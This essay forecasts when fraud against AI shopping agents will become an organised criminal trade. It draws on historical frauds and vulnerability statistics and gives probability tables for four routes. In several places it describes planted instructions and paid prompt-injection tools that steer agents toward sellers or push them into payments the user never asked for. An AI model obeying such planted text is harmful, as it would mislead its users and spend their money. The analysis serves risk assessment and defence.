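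At a conference in 2012, the security researcher Kristin Paget wirelessly read a volunteer's contactless card, copied the data onto a blank card and paid herself $15. The equipment cost a few hundred dollars. Yet British banks said for years that they had no recorded case of a contactless theft from a card still in its owner's possession.

A thief who could read a contactless card still had trouble stealing money with it. He had to stand next to each victim, could take only a small sum at a time, and had to receive the money through a merchant account, which a bank could trace and close. When a trade in contactless fraud did appear, in about 2024, it used a different method. The security company ESET described criminals who persuaded people to install a malicious app and hold their card against their own phone, which relayed the card's signal to an accomplice at a cash machine.

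Voice assistants are an even closer parallel. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University in China gave them commands at pitches too high for people to hear. Some of these assistants could already order goods, but no criminal trade seems to have followed, perhaps because the goods would normally have gone to the owner's home.

It can be hard to tell whether criminals have ignored an attack. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) documents a French gang that made purchases worth nearly €600,000 around 2011, using a method for paying with stolen European bank cards without the PIN. Florêncio and Herley thought thieves had little reason to use this method.

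Most failed attacks leave no record, so five successes and two failures don't imply a success rate of 5 in 7. It is more useful to compare the cases, because the successful frauds had a payout route that worked for strangers and could be repeated thousands of times. By that standard, fake shops and steering by sellers of real products both look likely to grow, with perhaps an 80% chance each of industrialising eventually. Commission capture also has a payout route, but ordinary coupon companies may take the money first, so 50% seems fairer. Payments the user never requested ("forced payments" below) get 40% because they most resemble contactless skimming, in that the sums are small and a bank can reverse them.

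### What speeds the work up and what slows it down

A newcomer no longer has to build a forum, find customers or learn to write convincing English. Injection tools are already offered for a monthly fee, and the program in *BrowseSafe++* could rewrite failed attacks without human help. Access to good models is also cheap, and IT Pro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes sellers who offer it below the official price. But many of their buyers live in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services, so this trade is weaker evidence of criminal demand than a reader would assume from the headline.

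Buyers also struggle to use what they buy. Sophos found forum members asking one another for help with basic setup as well as criminal techniques. In June 2026, Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* reported that criminals mainly used AI to speed up routine tasks, such as drafting phishing messages, and had not taken up the fully autonomous hacking that many people had expected. A crew that uses AI this way can run its existing frauds faster, so it has less reason to try a new one.

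The main obstacle to industrialising these attacks is that agents still buy very little, so most attackers would do better to target people. Reversible card payments and sudden updates to agents also hold attackers back. The updates hardly affect a seller who relies on false reviews, because stopping that seller would require the agent to distrust the reviews themselves.

### Twice as many flaws, but not twice as many attacks

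Software security offers a quantified example of how AI affects an existing criminal trade. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted more than 100,000 new ones between January and mid-November 2026. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that this was more than twice the total for 2025 and that, according to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the new flaws with AI.

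*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that attackers used only about 1.4% of published flaws, or 1,363. Even if that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws will grow as the total does. With seven weeks of 2026 left, the count was already 54% higher than the 884 flaws VulnCheck (2026) added to its list of exploited flaws in all of 2025.

That increase may be too high. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. To reach 1,363 by mid-November, attackers would have had to more than double their monthly rate after June. This is possible, but the two counts may also cover different things.

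Other measurements vary widely. The Next Web reports that exploited flaws grew by 10% from one half-year to the next, while published flaws grew by 45%. A much narrower count by Google's researchers rose from 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*), an increase of 71%.

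The median time from a flaw's publication to its first use by attackers also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, according to Cornelißen. But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025.

AI therefore doubled the supply of possible attacks, but actual attacks rose by much less and the typical delay shrank by a third. If the same holds for agents, a large increase in planted instructions would cause a smaller increase in theft, and the fraud would mature about 1.5 times as fast as its predecessors (120 ÷ 80 = 1.5). The comparison is loose because software flaws already have a well-developed market.

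AI may speed up copying the most. The Record reports that Google attributed the rise mainly to criminals who quickly turned published flaws into attacks, possibly by using AI to compare a program before and after it was fixed. Researchers have also published many attacks on agents, but when Google searched the web for planted instructions, it found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

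### How far off earlier forecasts were

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

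One of his explanations applies to agents. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. Anyone looking at the growth of agent orders, which Forter put at 197-fold in a year and Shopify at 3.3-fold, will be tempted to do the same.

Security forecasters made a similar mistake when they underestimated the number of new software flaws. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites a mid-year forecast by FIRST, an association of security teams, of about 66,000 new flaws for 2026. By mid-November, VulnCheck had counted 50% more than that.

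But not every forecast was too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. Todd also found that most people had correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. A criminal market depends on ordinary people changing how they shop and banks changing how they handle payments, and those changes may follow the pace of the economy more closely than that of test scores. Better models may help attackers, but they also make agents harder to fool. Todd's finding justifies giving more weight to a fast timetable without ruling out a slow one.

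### From lags to probabilities

The five frauds took 5, 5, 6, 7 and 15 years to get from the first documented abuse to a public case. If the first documented abuse of agents dates from mid-2026, two and a half years will have passed by the end of 2028 and four and a half by the end of 2030. None of the five frauds produced a public case that quickly. The table shows the results if agent fraud develops faster. The weights are judgements, centred on the factor of 1.5 from software flaws and tilted upwards because of Todd's finding.

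| Pace compared with the older frauds | Weight | Public case by end of 2028 | Public case by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 30% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Twice as fast | 25% | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Three times as fast | 15% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The weighted averages are 22% for 2028 and 50% for 2030. These assume that the fraud does grow, so they still need multiplying by the chance of that. For steering by 2030:

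0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40

The forecasts below use this calculation as a starting point where it applies, with adjustments for each route. They are rough estimates, so differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful. Each cell gives the chance by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030.

| Payout route | One operation shown to have taken over $1 million | Three unrelated groups shown to use the same paid service | Yearly losses above $1 billion |
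|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by sellers of real products | 5% / 16% / 40% | 30% / 55% / 85% | 1% / 3% / 12% |
| Fake shops | 4% / 13% / 35% | 10% / 25% / 55% | 1% / 3% / 12% |
| Commission capture | 1% / 4% / 15% | 3% / 8% / 25% | under 1% / 1% / 3% |
| Forced payments | 1% / 4% / 12% | 5% / 15% / 40% | under 1% / 1% / 4% |
| Any route (for losses, all routes together) | 8% / 25% / 55% | 35% / 60% / 88% | 2% / 6% / 22% |

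Steering counts here only if the seller used false content or planted instructions. A fake shop's income counts only if an AI recommended the shop to the buyer or an agent made the purchase. Commission counts only if the affiliate broke the programme's rules. This excludes disputes like the one over Honey unless a court rules against the company.

The chance that at least one route meets all three conditions for an industrialised attack is about 4% by the end of 2027, 17% by the end of 2028 and 45% by the end of 2030.

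### The first proven million

The first operation to take $1 million will probably do so well before anyone proves it. The chance that an operation will have taken that much, proven or not, is about 50% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2030.

Steering has the highest chance of a proven case because some GEO providers may already be close to the threshold. A Chinese regulator could examine a provider's invoices without waiting for a trial, which is the main reason the estimate for 2027 is above zero. The history of fake reviews lowers the estimate because that trade has had many small customers and few large ones.

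Fake-shop crews know how to collect money, but it is harder to prove that their customers came through AI. If 5% of a shop's buyers arrived through chatbots, the shop would have to take $20 million in total before sales to those buyers passed $1 million. Police who seize the shop's records may have no reason to work out where each buyer came from.

No case of commission capture with agents has been documented, so the time to industrialisation can't be counted from mid-2026. The forecast therefore lowers the calculated 25% for 2030 to 15%. The same method gives 20% for forced payments, which the forecast lowers to 12% because the main agents ask the user to approve each purchase, and because scams that take a few dollars at a time need many payments to make much money.

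### Customers of the same service

This outcome should arrive sooner, since in four of the five older frauds an organised operation or service appeared within two years of the first documented abuse. Services aimed at agents are already on sale, but evidence about their customers is missing. A journalist or regulator would need to show that three unrelated clients of one GEO provider had published false content. Some providers claim 200 clients, so this doesn't seem difficult for someone with access to their records.

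The 31 businesses that Microsoft found planting recommendations through "Summarize with AI" buttons don't settle the matter, because the tools were free.

For forced payments, the evidence would more likely come from matching text on unrelated websites. Security companies are already looking for such matches, but they could mistake copying for a shared supplier, as Sewani may have done. Commission capture is the least likely to industrialise because a dishonest affiliate has little reason to buy help.

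### Why $1 billion is a long way off

Agents' orders came to about 0.04% of US online spending in the busiest week of 2026. Americans spend roughly $1.2 trillion a year online, so at that share agents would handle $480 million a year. Even if criminals stole all of it, they would take less than half of $1 billion.

Normal fraud rates are far lower. The *Nilson Report*, a payments newsletter, put worldwide card fraud losses in 2023 at a little under 7 cents per $100 spent. At that rate, agents would have to handle about $1.5 trillion of purchases to produce $1 billion of losses. If fraudsters did ten times as well against agents, $150 billion would be enough, still over 300 times the current US figure.

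Recommendations leave more room for large losses. If AI-referred sales are near the rough ceiling of 2% of online revenue, they come to $24 billion a year in the United States. Losses of $1 billion would be 4% of that, which seems too high for now. If the share grew to 20% by 2030, a loss rate of 0.4% would produce losses of about $1 billion. Wrongly paid commission alone would reach $1 billion if it were paid on $20 billion of orders at the usual rate of 5%.

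Losses from steering are also hard to measure. Someone who buys a mediocre vacuum on false advice loses the difference in value between it and a better one, and may never find out. The forecast counts only estimates based on payments, complaints or controlled comparisons. It excludes figures calculated by multiplying traffic by an average price, as White Ops did with Methbot, although somebody will very probably publish one above $1 billion before 2030.

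### Other published forecasts

Nobody seems to have published estimates of how likely any of these outcomes is by a given date. Google expected the scale and sophistication of planted instructions to grow in the near future. It reasoned that AI systems, which used to be too unreliable to carry out an attacker's instructions, are now more capable and therefore more valuable targets, and that attackers can use agents of their own to cut costs.

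Proofpoint expected that in the following months organisations would encounter the techniques it had found on forums. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) dates that prediction to the end of July 2026. Both companies sell security products, and neither said how much growth it expected or by when, so it would be hard to prove them wrong. Their forecasts point in the same direction as the table above, and neither company predicted large losses.

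### What would change the numbers

Each observation below would move one of the forecasts for the end of 2030. The sizes of the changes are judgements too.

| Observation | Forecast affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator opens a case against a GEO provider over false content | Steering, $1 million | 40% to 60% |
| A repeat of the Apollo-9 test no longer fools the main chatbots | Steering, $1 million | 40% to 25% |
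| A large bank starts recording AI referrals in complaints about fake shops | Fake shops, $1 million | 35% to 50% |
| Chatbots show risky sites in fewer than 1% of answers to Podqi's questions | Fake shops, $1 million | 35% to 20% |
| An affiliate network sues over commission on agents' orders | Commission capture, $1 million | 15% to 35% |
| Most agent orders move to checkout protocols that use no cookies | Commission capture, $1 million | 15% to 7% |
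| A leading agent starts buying without approval by default | Forced payments, $1 million | 12% to 25% |
| Outside testers who adapt their attacks succeed less than 0.74% of the time against the main agents | Forced payments, $1 million | 12% to 5% |
| Investigators trace one paid tool to several unrelated scam sites | Forced payments, shared service | 40% to 70% |
| Agents place more than 5% of online orders by Black Friday 2028 | All routes, $1 billion | 22% to 40% |

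A proven case from one route should also make the others slightly more likely, because it would show other criminals the opportunity. A change outside AI could matter as much as anything in the table. If banks found a way to stop most scams that rely on deceiving people, criminals would have a reason to switch to attacking agents, which Proofpoint thinks they lack now.

A lack of public cases is also evidence, but it is weak at first because public cases of the older frauds took at least five years to appear. If no profit figure has been documented for any route by the end of 2027, the 55% chance of a proven $1 million operation by 2030 should fall to about 45%. If there is still none by the end of 2028, it should fall to about 30%.
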